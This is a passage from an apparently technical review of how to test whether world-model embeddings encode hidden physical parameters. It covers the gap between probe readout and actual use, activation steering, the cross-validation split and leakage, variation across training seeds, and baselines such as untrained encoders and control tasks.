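The results for mass show how far use can lag behind readout. The table compares a baseline, the model with the extra targets, and a model given the true parameters as input. All three received the object's position and velocity. The push rows concern the difference between pushing the object for 16 steps and applying no force. The error in the last row is 0 for a perfect forecast of that difference and 1 for a forecast of no effect.

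| Measure for mass | Baseline | Extra targets | True parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Slope ratio, recorded actions | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| Slope ratio, effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Error in the effect of a push | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The extra targets raised the probe's R² from 0.10 to 0.48, but the predicted effect of a push still depended on mass less than a quarter as strongly as it should have (a slope ratio below 0.25), and the error in that prediction did not fall. Part of this shortfall does not come from the embedding, because even the model that received the true mass reached a slope ratio of only 0.56. The model trained with the extra targets reached 57% of that model's R² and 41% of its slope ratio, so the gap between the two measures is smaller than the raw figures suggest.

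All three errors are also higher than the 0.51 that Tan and colleagues report for always predicting the average effect from the training data. The error row therefore cannot show much about how much knowing the mass helps, since none of the models predicted pushes well enough to benefit from it.

To find the cause, they froze the models and trained new heads to predict the push. On the model with the extra targets, a head trained to predict future embeddings had an error of 0.34, compared with 0.19 for one trained directly on the effect of the push. Giving the first head the true parameters lowered its error only to 0.33. They conclude that the head's training objective limits accuracy more than the content of the representation does.

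This is convincing for accuracy, but the conclusion does not hold for the use of mass. The head trained on the effect also reached an error of 0.19 on the frozen baseline, whose embedding held little information about mass. However, its slope ratio was only 0.06, compared with 0.60 for the same kind of head on the model with the extra targets. The lower error came mostly from better forecasts in general. To depend on mass, the head needed both a suitable objective and an embedding from which it could obtain the mass.

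For stiffness, by contrast, the slope ratios for recorded actions were close to the probe R². In the baseline, the R² was 0.67 and the slope ratio was 0.68. With the extra targets, they were 0.83 and 0.74. The models already had to predict peak contact force, which depends strongly on stiffness, so storing stiffness and using it both helped with that prediction.

### From forecasts to control

An agent can also use a parameter to forecast without choosing better actions. *JEPA-x* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three world models that a simulated robot arm used for planning. After training, all three received only camera images. Adding a training target that made the objects' positions easier to read raised the probe's R² from 0.978 to 0.991, but the robot's success rate only rose from 53.6% to 53.7%. The paper's own method also trained the predictions to match embeddings of the true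 physical future, which left R² at 0.978 but raised the success rate to 78.2%.

An R² of 0.978 leaves little room for improvement, so it is unsurprising that the extra readability helped so little. In a separate block-moving task, the same readout target raised R² from 0.88 to 0.98 and success from 64.9% to 70.2%. The positions are also visible in the images, unlike a hidden mass. The large gain in control at an unchanged R² is more informative, and a researcher who looked only at probe scores would have missed it.

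### Moving activations along the probe's direction

Interventions can also give positive results. Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026), in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, fitted probes to three models that generate video, including a probe for the direction of a rolling ball. They selected runs in which the ball would otherwise roll left and used this probe to push the activations towards "right" early in generation. In all three models, this made the ball roll right more often than a written instruction did. The instruction worked in 30%, 1.7% and 4% of runs. Pushing the activations towards "left" never reversed the ball, so the reversals were not just the result of disturbing the model.

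Kneifl and colleagues could not steer the other quantities they had probed, such as gravity. Their accurate probes for these quantities used activations averaged over many positions in the video, and adding the same averaged direction at every position did not work. Probes at full resolution would have needed more data. The failure reflects the limits of the available tools, so it does not show that the models do not use gravity.

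Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS divides each frame into 16 symbols and predicts the next symbols with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by gradually removing noise. In Breakout, linear probes predicted the ball's horizontal position with an R² of 0.85 from IRIS and 0.81 from DIAMOND, and the paddle's position almost perfectly from both.

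Zhang then intervened on a middle layer of IRIS while it predicted Breakout, moving the activations h along the unit direction ŵ of each probe:

h′ = h + α·ŵ

The predictions changed more as α grew. The KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution over symbols is from the old one, had a correlation of about 0.97 with the size of α for the ball's two coordinates and for the paddle. At the largest reported shift, moving along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of moving along the ball's. Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations and relies more on the paddle's.

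The correlation is much weaker evidence than it appears. KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and can never be negative, so for modest shifts it grows roughly in proportion to α² along any direction that affects the output. If α takes evenly spaced values from zero upwards, the correlation between α and α² is about 0.97. A random direction could therefore produce the same correlation, and Zhang reports no comparison with one. KL divergence also doesn't measure whether the predicted ball moved as it should have according to the probe.

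The factor of 16 also doesn't show that the paddle matters more. A shift of α along ŵ changes the probe's reading by α times the length of its weight vector, so the same α can correspond to a small movement of the ball and a large movement of the paddle. A fairer test would shift both by the same number of pixels and check where they appear in the predicted frame.

Even a correct change in the next frame may not last. *Compact but Moving* (2026) makes this point and describes an experiment by Liu and Chen in which the change did last. In a simulated world with two objects, they made a single edit to a model's hidden state, confined to four dimensions, to request a different velocity. The edit redirected the model's predictions for the next 12 steps.

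## What the cross-validated error measures, and the role of training seeds

All three views of recovery rely at some point on a probe's held-out error, if only to find a direction to edit. That error depends on which embeddings the experimenter holds out. The same embeddings can give a perfect score with one split and an R² far below zero with another, and both scores can be correct because they measure different things.

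### Four ways to hold data out

Suppose an experimenter records 20 episodes with each of ten pendulum lengths and takes 50 histories from each episode. The experimenter has four natural choices of what to hold out.

| Held out | What the fitting data still contain | Question the error answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single histories | Other moments of the same episodes | Can the probe fill gaps in an episode it already has labels for? |
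| Whole episodes | Other episodes with the same rods | Can it recognise a familiar length in a new episode? |
| Whole lengths | Other lengths, mostly on both sides | Can it read a length for which it has no labelled example? |
| A range of lengths | Only lengths outside that range | Can it read lengths beyond its labelled examples? |

Random folds hold out single histories, so they test the easiest kind of prediction. *Prediction & Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data* (2020) makes a similar distinction for measurements taken at many places and times. Ordinary cross-validation seems to estimate the error of filling in missing readings at known locations. Estimating the error at a new location requires leaving out all the readings from one location at a time.

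The table covers only the probe's labels. The encoder has its own training contexts, so the probe's training data can include a rod that the encoder's does not. This was almost certainly true of the 10 m rod in Ndir and colleagues' work.

When every episode has its own parameter value, as in PokeWorld, holding out episodes also holds out parameter values, so there is no need to choose between the two. Tan and colleagues fit their probes on 1,600 episodes and score them on 800 others, and almost no two episodes share a mass. Because the 1,600 training masses are spread between 0.5 and 3, the score measures how well the probes interpolate between closely spaced masses.

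### A perfect score from a lookup table

The answers can differ widely, as a small example shows. A parameter takes the values 1 to 5, and an encoder with one coordinate places them at positions 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. All histories with the same value have the same position. The probe is a lookup table that returns the label stored at a position or, if there is none, the average of the labels at the adjacent occupied positions.

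| Position | True value | Prediction, random folds | Prediction, value held out | Squared error, value held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 | 12.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

With random folds, the fitting data contain every value, so the error is zero and R² is 1. When whole values are held out, the squared errors sum to 35.5 and the MSE is 7.1. The variance of the values is 2, so R² is 1 − 7.1/2 = −2.55.

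The encoder distinguishes all five values perfectly, as the random folds correctly show. But the order in which it places them doesn't help the probe predict a value missing from its training data. If the encoder had placed the values in their natural order, the same probe would have had an MSE of 0.4 and an R² of 0.8 with values held out, and all of the error would have come from the lowest and highest values.

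Holding out single histories causes a more serious problem when the embedding contains traces of the episode. Suppose an embedding stores only the pendulum's starting angle, which the simulator draws at random for each episode, independently of length. A probe that copies the label of the nearest embedding will copy it from another history in the same episode, so its prediction will always be correct. With whole episodes held out, the probe copies the length of an unrelated episode, so its MSE is about twice the variance of length and its R² is about −1. The perfect score from holding out single histories is therefore not evidence of recovery, since the embedding contains no information about length.

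Leakage occurs when the probe gets the held-out answers by a route other than the relationship under test. Whether having the same parameter value in both the training and held-out data counts as leakage depends on the claim. This overlap is harmless if the claim is that an embedding distinguishes ten known lengths, but it invalidates the claim that a probe can read any length in the range.

### How much the split changes real scores

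Medical researchers have found the same problem with data from people instead of rods. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) used a random forest to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from the motion sensors of phones that 30 people carried. With data from only two people, the forest misclassified about 2% of records when the folds mixed the two people's records, and 27% when it was tested on a person left out of the fitting data. With more people and more folds, the error on left-out people fell to about 7%, while the error with mixed records hardly changed.

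They also simulated patients to measure the true error on new ones. Holding out whole patients estimated this error closely, while letting records from the same patient appear in both the training and test sets gave an estimate that was much too low. The gap between the two estimates was widest when there were few patients, because a random forest can then easily tell them apart. Studies of hidden contexts often use between five and eleven context values, so the gap is likely to be large there too.

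The size of the effect also depends on the method. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) examines methods for detecting a language model's wrong answers to questions about scientists, and compares random splits with splits that keep all questions about one scientist together. It scores each method by AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Random splits raised the AUROC of a small neural network by 0.14 to 0.19 in the three models tested, for example from 0.765 to 0.904, but raised that of another method by less than 0.03 on the same questions.

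Sometimes the split makes almost no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe that detects errors in a model's reasoning scored 0.995 with ordinary folds and 0.996 when all variants of a problem stayed in one fold. It also scored above 0.91 on every type of error left out of its fitting data, a test equivalent to predicting an unseen length.

Leakage can also lower a score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes data made of pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. A random split often puts one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the training example closest to a held-out example has the wrong label. The probe's accuracy was 0.244 with a random split, well below chance, and 0.56 when pairs stayed together. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) used probes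 on a language model's activations to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, and corrected some scores that were too high and others that were too low. After Kirin kept pairs together and changed how the inputs were shortened, one probe's accuracy fell from 84.5% to about 61%, and another's rose from 21.75% to 54.9%.

In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Little objects that holding out whole groups removes part of the pattern from the fitting data and tests the model on a different distribution, so the model may underfit and the error may be too high. This is a fair concern when there are few contexts. With only five lengths, a probe fitted on four must predict across a large gap, and it might do better on a sixth length once it has labels for all five. But when the claim is about unseen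 lengths, the test should include this mismatch, because every unseen length creates one. Little suggests trying both splits, with and without whole groups held out, and investigating any discrepancy. This takes little extra work for frozen embeddings, and in the example with five values, the two scores, 1 and −2.55, together describe the embedding much better than either alone.

### The eleven Ant masses again

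The choice of folds also changes the error of always guessing the mean, and so changes what counts as a good score. The mean has to be computed from the fitting data. If the heaviest masses are all held out for testing, that mean is lower and the guess misses them by more.

With random folds and many embeddings per mass, the mean mass in the fitting data for Ant is always close to 50.1, and predicting that mean gives a mean squared error of 991, the variance of the masses. The eleven evaluation masses could instead be assigned to the folds in consecutive blocks of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 2.

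| Held-out masses | Mean of the other masses | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 20 | 65.0 | 9,146 |
| 30, 40 | 53.4 | 730 |
| 50, 60 | 49.0 | 122 |
| 70, 80 | 44.6 | 1,904 |
| 90, 100 | 40.1 | 6,076 |

The total is about 17,978, and dividing by 11 gives an MSE of about 1,634. Other ways of holding out whole masses give values in between. The last column of the next table compares each baseline with the joint encoder's reported MSE of 1,108, using one minus the ratio of the two.

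| Folds | MSE of guessing the fitting mean | Score of an MSE of 1,108 |
|---|---|---|
| Random embeddings | 991 | −0.12 |
| One mass at a time | 1,199 | 0.08 |
| Whole masses in random groups (average) | 1,215 | 0.09 |
| Whole masses in consecutive blocks | 1,634 | 0.32 |

The same reported error is worse than a constant guess in the first row and clearly better than one in the last. The Pendulum score is only indirect evidence for the first row. A sentence in the paper describing the folds would have settled whether the Ant probe failed.

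scikit-learn's *Cross-validation* guide notes that the library's standard function averages the scores of the folds. With R² as the score, that average can be absurd when each fold holds only a few parameter values. In the fold with masses 90 and 100, the variance of the true values is only 25, so the constant guess gets an R² of about −121. Its average R² over the five blocks is about −44, although a single calculation from all the errors and the overall variance gives 1 − 1,634/991 = −0.65. With one value per fold, the variance is zero and R² is undefined. Combining the squared errors from all folds and dividing once, by the error of guessing each fold's fitting mean, is safer.

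### Why a random forest cannot extrapolate

A forest is poorly suited to held-out ranges because it only averages labels from its fitting data, as the 10 m rod example showed. Suppose an Ant embedding consisted of the mass itself. With the consecutive blocks above, a forest fitted without 90 and 100 would predict 80 for both, and one fitted without 1, 10 and 20 would predict 30 for all three. In the middle blocks it would predict the nearest mass in its fitting data, which is off by 10 each time. Its MSE would be about 222, and three quarters of that would come from the two end blocks. With random folds its MSE would be zero. A linear probe would have no error in either case.

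A linear probe can extrapolate, but only along a straight line. If the embedding stores 1/l for a rod of length l, a line fitted to rods of 0.5 m and 1.5 m predicts 1.7 m for a rod of 2.5 m. So a failure on a held-out range may come from the probe, even if the encoder represents the new values correctly. Comparing two probes with different assumptions takes little compute and can show whether the probe is at fault.

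### One probe per training seed

Cross-validation folds all come from one encoder's data, while each training seed produces a different encoder. Suppose one seed gives the embedding z = c and another gives z = −c, where the parameter c has a mean of zero. A linear probe fitted to either embedding has an R² of 1. If the first probe is applied to the second encoder, it predicts −c when the true value is c. The error is 2c, so the MSE is four times the variance of c and R² is 1 − 4 = −3.

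Pooling the data from the two encoders doesn't help. The examples from one seed have a slope of +1 and those from the other a slope of −1, so the best common slope is zero. The pooled linear probe therefore always predicts the mean and has an R² of 0. If c is distributed symmetrically around zero, even a flexible probe can't do better, because each value of z is equally likely to come from c = z or c = −z.

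Smaller differences between encoders also matter. Suppose two independent parameters have equal variance, and a second encoder's embedding is the first encoder's rotated by an angle φ. When the first encoder's probe is applied to the second embedding, its R² for each parameter is 2cos φ − 1. At 60 degrees this is zero, although both embeddings contain the same information.

A phrase such as "5-fold cross-validation averaged over ten seeds" therefore normally means that cross-validation is run separately for each seed. The experimenter fits five probes to each seed's encoder, 50 in all, and averages the ten resulting scores.

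Holding out whole seeds would make sense only after aligning the embeddings. To do that, the experimenter passes the same histories through both encoders and stacks the results, centred on zero, as the rows of matrices Z₁ and Z₂. The experimenter then looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

‖Z₂Q − Z₁‖²

The singular value decomposition Z₂ᵀZ₁ = UΣVᵀ gives Q = UVᵀ. In the example with opposite signs, Q is −1, and the first probe works perfectly on the aligned embedding. If the encoders differ by an affine map, a regression from one embedding to the other has to replace Q.

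The histories used for alignment should not reappear in the test, and the alignment should not use their parameter labels. If a probe still works after alignment, that is evidence that separate training runs learn the same representation up to the chosen class of transformations. This is a stronger claim than a good score within each seed can support. It is close to what identifiability theory predicts, but the usual check does not test it.

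### Why the spread across folds is not an error bar

Many papers give the standard deviation across folds, or treat the n held-out errors as n independent measurements. They are not independent. Errors in the same fold come from the same probe. With five folds, any two probes share three quarters of their fitting data, and each fold's test data help to fit the other four probes. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, wrote the variance of the cross-validated error as

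Var = σ²/n + ((m − 1)/n) · ω + ((n − m)/n) · γ

Here m is the number of examples per fold, σ² the variance of a single example's error, ω the covariance of two errors in the same fold, and γ the covariance of two errors in different folds. Suppose n = 100, m = 20, σ² = 1, and both covariances are 0.02. The true variance is 0.0298, but the usual formula, which ignores the covariances, gives about 0.0098, so the correct error bar is about 1.7 times as long as the one from the usual formula.

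Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula based on the errors from one cross-validation run can estimate this variance without bias for every distribution. Such a formula has to combine products of errors, and the average product contains the squared mean error plus a variance or covariance. The squared mean cancels only if the three weights sum to zero, but the weights in the equation above, 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, sum to 1. They also point out that repeating the cross-validation with new random folds does not solve the problem, because the repetitions reuse the same data.

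The bias can be large. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) simulated a classifier with 90 examples and 1,000 inputs, of which only four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. To estimate how far cross-validation estimates typically are from the true error, they run a smaller cross-validation inside each fitting set and compare its estimate with the error on the data left out. This takes many more fits, which is practical for ridge regression. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this computation.

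Bates and colleagues also show that for ordinary linear regression, cross-validation estimates the average error of probes fitted on many datasets of the same size, and gives little information about the error of the particular probe fitted on all the data. That limitation matters to someone about to deploy the probe, but the average error suits a test of recovery quite well, because the claim is about the embedding and the experimenter usually discards the probe afterwards.

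The formulas assume independent examples, so they fail if the experimenter counts the wrong units. A thousand histories from one rod share a single length, so they count as one example when testing whether a probe can read new lengths. Similarly, Ant has eleven masses and so provides eleven examples for testing whether a probe can read new masses, however many embeddings there are per mass. The spread of the error across masses is therefore more informative than its spread across embeddings.

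### Seeds as replicates

Even a perfect error bar for one encoder would not support a claim about a training method. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish an agent, the product of one training run, from the algorithm that produces it. They compare the agent to one laboratory rat and the algorithm to the subspecies. Agents differ because each starts with different weights and learns from its own experience. Claiming that joint training produces more informative embeddings therefore requires many encoders per method, whereas claiming that a particular encoder represents length requires only that encoder and a sound split.

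Adding cross-validation folds is not a substitute for training with more seeds. If R² varies between encoders with a standard deviation of 0.10 and cross-validation adds an error of 0.03, removing the cross-validation error still leaves an uncertainty of 0.10 for a single seed. Averaging over ten seeds reduces the uncertainty to about 0.03, even with the cross-validation error included. The three split seeds in *PhyLatent* do not count as replicates of training, because a split seed only determines which episodes the probe is fitted on and leaves the encoder unchanged.

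Scores can vary widely between encoders trained with different seeds. In one PokeWorld comparison, Tan and colleagues trained a vision-only model with three next-step prediction heads and read the object's position from its embedding. The average R² over three seeds was 0.34, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If the scores are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the average is 0.34 ± 0.57, which rules out very little. When the heads instead predicted 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead, the average R² was 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.04, so three seeds gave a much more precise estimate.

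Resampling does not make up for having few seeds. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider compute 95% intervals by bootstrapping over four seeds, which means drawing four scores with replacement many times and recording the spread of their average. With four scores, such an interval is typically about half as wide as the standard one based on the t distribution, so the differences they report should fall well outside the interval before a reader relies on them.

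Comparing two methods requires knowing the uncertainty of the difference between them. Ndir and colleagues give no spread for their ten seeds. The two Ant errors differ by 114, which would be significant at the 5% level in an ordinary t test only if the standard deviation across seeds were below about 121. An encoder's MSE could easily vary by more than that when the average is above 1,100, so the Ant ranking may be due to chance.

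Pairing makes comparisons more precise. If both methods train on the same five datasets and the second has a higher R² by 0.04 to 0.06 on every one, the improvement is convincing even if R² ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 between datasets. An unpaired test would miss it because of that variation. The pairs have to share something that affects the score, such as training data or test episodes. A shared seed number is not enough, since two different networks that start from seed 7 have little in common. Kirin paired two small networks on the same 8,000 test cases and found accuracies of 64.9% and 65.6%, each with an interval of about one point either way. The interval for their difference ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, about half as wide as if the networks had been tested on separate cases. Kirin called the result unresolved, using a criterion fixed in advance.

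### Choosing the probe's settings

A probe has settings, such as the ridge penalty, the depth of the trees or the layer it reads. Trying many settings and reporting only the best cross-validated score overstates the probe's performance. For example, if 20 settings all have a true R² of zero and their estimates vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best will score about 0.09 on average.

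A nested split prevents this by using the outer folds only for scoring. Within each outer fitting set, the experimenter chooses the setting by a second cross-validation, refits the probe with that setting on the whole set, and scores it once on the outer fold. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, this requires 505 fits, which take seconds for ridge regression on a ten-number embedding. Rescaling the coordinates or reducing their number should also use only the fitting data, as advised in scikit-learn's documentation.

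The inner and outer folds have to hold out the same kind of unit. If the outer folds hold out whole lengths but the inner ones hold out random histories, the inner loop will favour settings that let the probe act as a lookup table, such as very deep trees or a tiny penalty. The outer score will still be a valid estimate of the probe's error on unseen lengths, but the probe's settings will have been chosen for the wrong task.

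## Whether a score reflects the encoder, the probe or the data

Suppose a probe predicts an object's stiffness from an embedding with an R² of 0.50 on whole held-out episodes. The encoder may have learned to extract stiffness during training. But the probe may have calculated stiffness from measurements that the encoder merely passed on, or the measurements may reveal stiffness so clearly that even a network with random weights would preserve the information. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter repeats the test, changing one part at a time.

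| Comparison | What the experimenter does | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing the mean | Predicts the average of the fitting data every time | The parameter varies so little that any guess is close |
| Shuffled targets | Permutes the true values and refits the probe | The fitting or scoring procedure inflates the score |
| Random vectors | Replaces each embedding with random numbers | The probe can score well without any information |
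| Untrained encoder | Uses the same network with its initial random weights | The inputs and architecture already make the parameter readable |
| Raw observations | Fits the probe to the encoder's inputs | The probe does all the calculation |
| Recovery reference | Trains a strong supervised model on the encoder's inputs | A low score means that the observations lack the information |

Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat because even the most powerful probe would score about zero on them, as both probes did in the lane-change study by Mammen and colleagues. The comparison is a useful check on the procedure, but it can't show how much of the real score is due to the probe.

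### Control tasks and selectivity

Much of the concern about strong probes comes from research on language. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also built a control task in which each distinct word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

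| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task, so its small advantage on the real task may come from memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer made the network more selective. Dropout, a popular method that randomly switches off units during fitting, did not reliably help.

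For hidden parameters, the equivalent of a word is a context value. Suppose an experimenter has ten rods and reassigns their lengths at random, so that every history of the 0.1 m rod might be labeled 4.64 m. With random folds, a forest that can tell the rods apart will predict the false lengths well too. A linear probe can also fit them. If each rod has its own fixed embedding of q numbers, the probe's average R² on the reassigned lengths is q/9, which is 0.22 for two coordinates and 1 for nine. If the folds hold out whole rods, no probe can predict the random label of a rod it has not seen, so the control is no longer needed. For the Pendulum embeddings of Ndir and colleagues, the reassignment would also usually give the dominant 10 m label to a different rod, which would test whether the forest can tell the short rods apart.

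The experimenter also has to shuffle the parameter values among whole episodes, not single histories. For example, the embedding that stores only a pendulum's starting angle gets a meaningless perfect score when the folds hold out single histories. Shuffling the pendulum lengths among single histories makes the control score collapse, so the perfect score looks genuine. If all histories in an episode still share a length after the shuffle, the control score stays perfect too, which exposes the leak.

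Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use shuffled targets mainly to put errors on a common scale. For each physical quantity, they train one control network that receives the true state but learns from shuffled values, then score it against the real values in held-out episodes. They report each probe's mean absolute error (MAE) as

normalised error = 100 · MAE of the probe / MAE of the control

Shuffling breaks the link between input and target, so the control can do little better than predict the mean. An error of 100% is therefore roughly the error from predicting the mean, and this scale makes errors in degrees comparable with errors in metres per second. But the control involves no encoder, so it cannot show how well the probe would predict the parameters from an untrained encoder's embeddings.

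In most conditions, the probes' errors were up to 7% of the control's for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities. If the probe and control errors have distributions of the same shape, R² is one minus the square of this ratio, so even 22% corresponds to an R² of about 0.95. Two of the world models had velocity errors of 130.6% and 130.4% when they were given only one camera frame of a cart and pole. A still image contains no velocity, so the error should be near 100%. The two models differ greatly, so their nearly equal errors suggest that much of the excess comes from something they share, such as the control or the test data.

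Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for weak probes. They treat probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which measures how much knowing the embedding z reduces uncertainty about the target c. If H(c) is the initial uncertainty and L is the probe's expected log loss, then

I(c; z) ≥ H(c) − L

A better probe has a lower loss and brings this bound closer to the true value, so Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best probe available. However, the encoder computes z from the history x alone, so z cannot contain more information about c than x does, or I(c; z) ≤ I(c; x). By this measure, no encoder can score higher than one that copies its input. A strong probe is therefore right for testing whether the information is present, but a claim that the encoder has made a parameter easier to read still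 needs a limited probe and a control.

Control tasks can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that prompts the language model itself reached 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech. That would make it the least selective probe, but other experiments in the paper suggested otherwise. One possible reason is that a rich representation makes arbitrary labels easier to memorise, in which case accuracy on the control task reflects the representation as well as the probe.

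### Touch as an input and as a target

Tan and colleagues used controlled comparisons to find which part of training makes stiffness readable in PokeWorld. Besides images, some of their world models received touch and the finger's motion as inputs, were trained to predict them, or did both.

| Extra inputs | Extra targets | R² for stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | −0.03 |
| touch, finger motion | none | −0.01 |
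| none | finger motion | −0.01 |
| none | touch | 0.43 |
| none | touch, finger motion | 0.47 |
| touch, finger motion | touch, finger motion | 0.50 |

Receiving touch made no difference unless the model also had to predict it. This result does not depend on the linear probe, because a neural probe also scored zero on the model that only received touch. Tan and colleagues varied the loss weight on errors in predicting touch at moments of contact. As they lowered this weight from 4 to 1, 0.25 and 0, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, 0.10 and 0.00. These figures come from one training seed, but the steady decline is strong evidence that the touch target is responsible for the stiffness score.

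Their explanation is that a network trained on squared error learns to predict the average outcome, so storing a parameter reduces its error only if the parameter changes that average. Stiffness hardly changes how the object moves, but it strongly affects the peak contact force.

To judge whether 0.50 is a good score, Tan and colleagues trained a recurrent network, their recovery reference, to predict the parameters directly from 16 steps of raw sensor data and actions. They also fitted ridge regression to the same raw data and, in a separate experiment, trained a world model with the true parameters as additional targets.

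| Readout | Log mass | Drag | Log stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression on raw data | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Ridge regression on the embedding | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Recovery reference | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| Ridge regression after training on the parameters | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

A linear probe recovers all three parameters better from the embedding than from the raw data, so the encoder does some of the calculation. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes a similar comparison for an agent that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban, using probes on the raw observation as the baseline. In PokeWorld, the linear probe on the embedding still falls short of the recovery reference for each parameter, so the observations contain considerably more information about the parameters than the probe obtains from the embedding.

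However, a model can score higher than the reference. The model trained on the parameters did so for all three, perhaps because it had 4,000 labelled episodes to learn from and the reference had at most 1,600. The reference is even weaker for models that receive only images. Without touch and finger data, it scored −0.03 for stiffness, while the image-only model trained to predict touch scored 0.43. Tan and colleagues built the image-only reference from the object's path, which they extracted from the images, and left out the finger, but the world model received images that showed both. The reference of 0.78 is a fair comparison for the model that scored 0.50, but not for the one that scored 0.43, because that model had no touch input. A low reference score may result from a weak reference model, so it does not prove that the data lack the information.

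### What an untrained encoder already provides

Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on RH20T, a set of recordings from real robot arms. The recordings have no labels for hidden parameters, so the probes predicted the force at the robot's wrist, in tasks absent from training. All the encoders below received images, the arm's pose and the force.

| Encoder | Current force, R² | Force 0.4 seconds later, R² |
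|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.91 | 0.38 |
| Trained to predict embeddings, pose and force | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Trained to predict embeddings only | −0.16 | −0.10 |

The untrained encoder scored at least as well on current force as the best trained one. Force is one of its inputs, and a random layer with many more outputs than inputs mixes the inputs but rarely loses information about them. If Tan and colleagues had not tested the untrained encoder, a score of 0.88 would have seemed to result from training.

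Training did improve predictions of future force. The untrained encoder scored 0.38, which a small network matched using only the current force and pose. The trained encoder scored 0.46, as did a recurrent network that read the whole raw history.

Training can also make information unreadable. Tan and colleagues describe the encoder in the last row as having only visual targets. These targets were the encoder's own future embeddings, so it could probably lower its loss by leaving out signals that are hard to predict. The arm's position is easy to predict because the recorded actions specify the next pose, and it remained readable with an R² of 0.96, which supports this explanation.

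Untrained networks do well in other studies too. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examines a network that learned to assemble molecules. A linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy, and for every property tested the untrained copy came within 0.036 of the trained network or beat it. Only the trained network produced good molecules, so training had worked, but the probes did not detect what it had changed.

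The choice of probe affects the comparison between trained and untrained networks. *RigidBench* (Jain and Wu, 2026) probed a large video model for the positions and contacts of simulated objects. A randomly initialised copy also scored above chance because its input already had a spatial layout. The benefit of training was clearest with a linear probe, since a neural probe could extract much of the same information from either network. In Hewitt and Liang's study, accuracy barely differed even with a linear probe, at 96.6% for ELMo's second layer and 96.3% for an untrained network on the same word vectors. Selectivity differed more, at 31.4 for ELMo and 20.6 for the untrained network.

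A simple compression of the data is another useful baseline. Mammen and colleagues compared their encoder with principal component analysis, using the single best coordinate of each. The encoder was better for a car's final lateral position (R² of 0.64 against 0.52) but worse for its change in speed (0.50 against 0.77). Comparing single coordinates mainly tests how well the axes line up with the physical quantities, so these figures do not measure how much information each method preserves overall.

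The untrained baseline is very easy to run for a context encoder, because the experimenter only has to skip training. It would be especially informative when the contexts differ enormously. For example, a 1 cm rod and a 10 m rod move so differently that random features of their motion would probably separate them.

### When the current state reveals the context

Raw histories can make a context readable in a less obvious way, because the context may have left its mark on the current state. Predictive headroom, the measure that Smirnov and colleagues use for what a context adds to next-state prediction, takes this into account. They calculate it as

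I(c; s′ | s, a) = E[ KL( T_c(· | s, a) ‖ T̄(· | s, a) ) ]

T_c is the distribution of next states in context c, and T̄ is the average of these distributions, weighted by how plausible each context is given s and a. KL is the divergence of T_c from T̄, and E is the average over the data.

Suppose a wind blows left or right with equal probability and always moves the agent by one cell. If the agent's position carries no information about the wind, the headroom is ln 2, or 0.69 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the position makes one direction 95% likely, the headroom falls to −0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05, or 0.20 nats. In that second case, a probe that receives only the position can predict the wind, coded as −1 for left and 1 for right, with an R² of 0.81.

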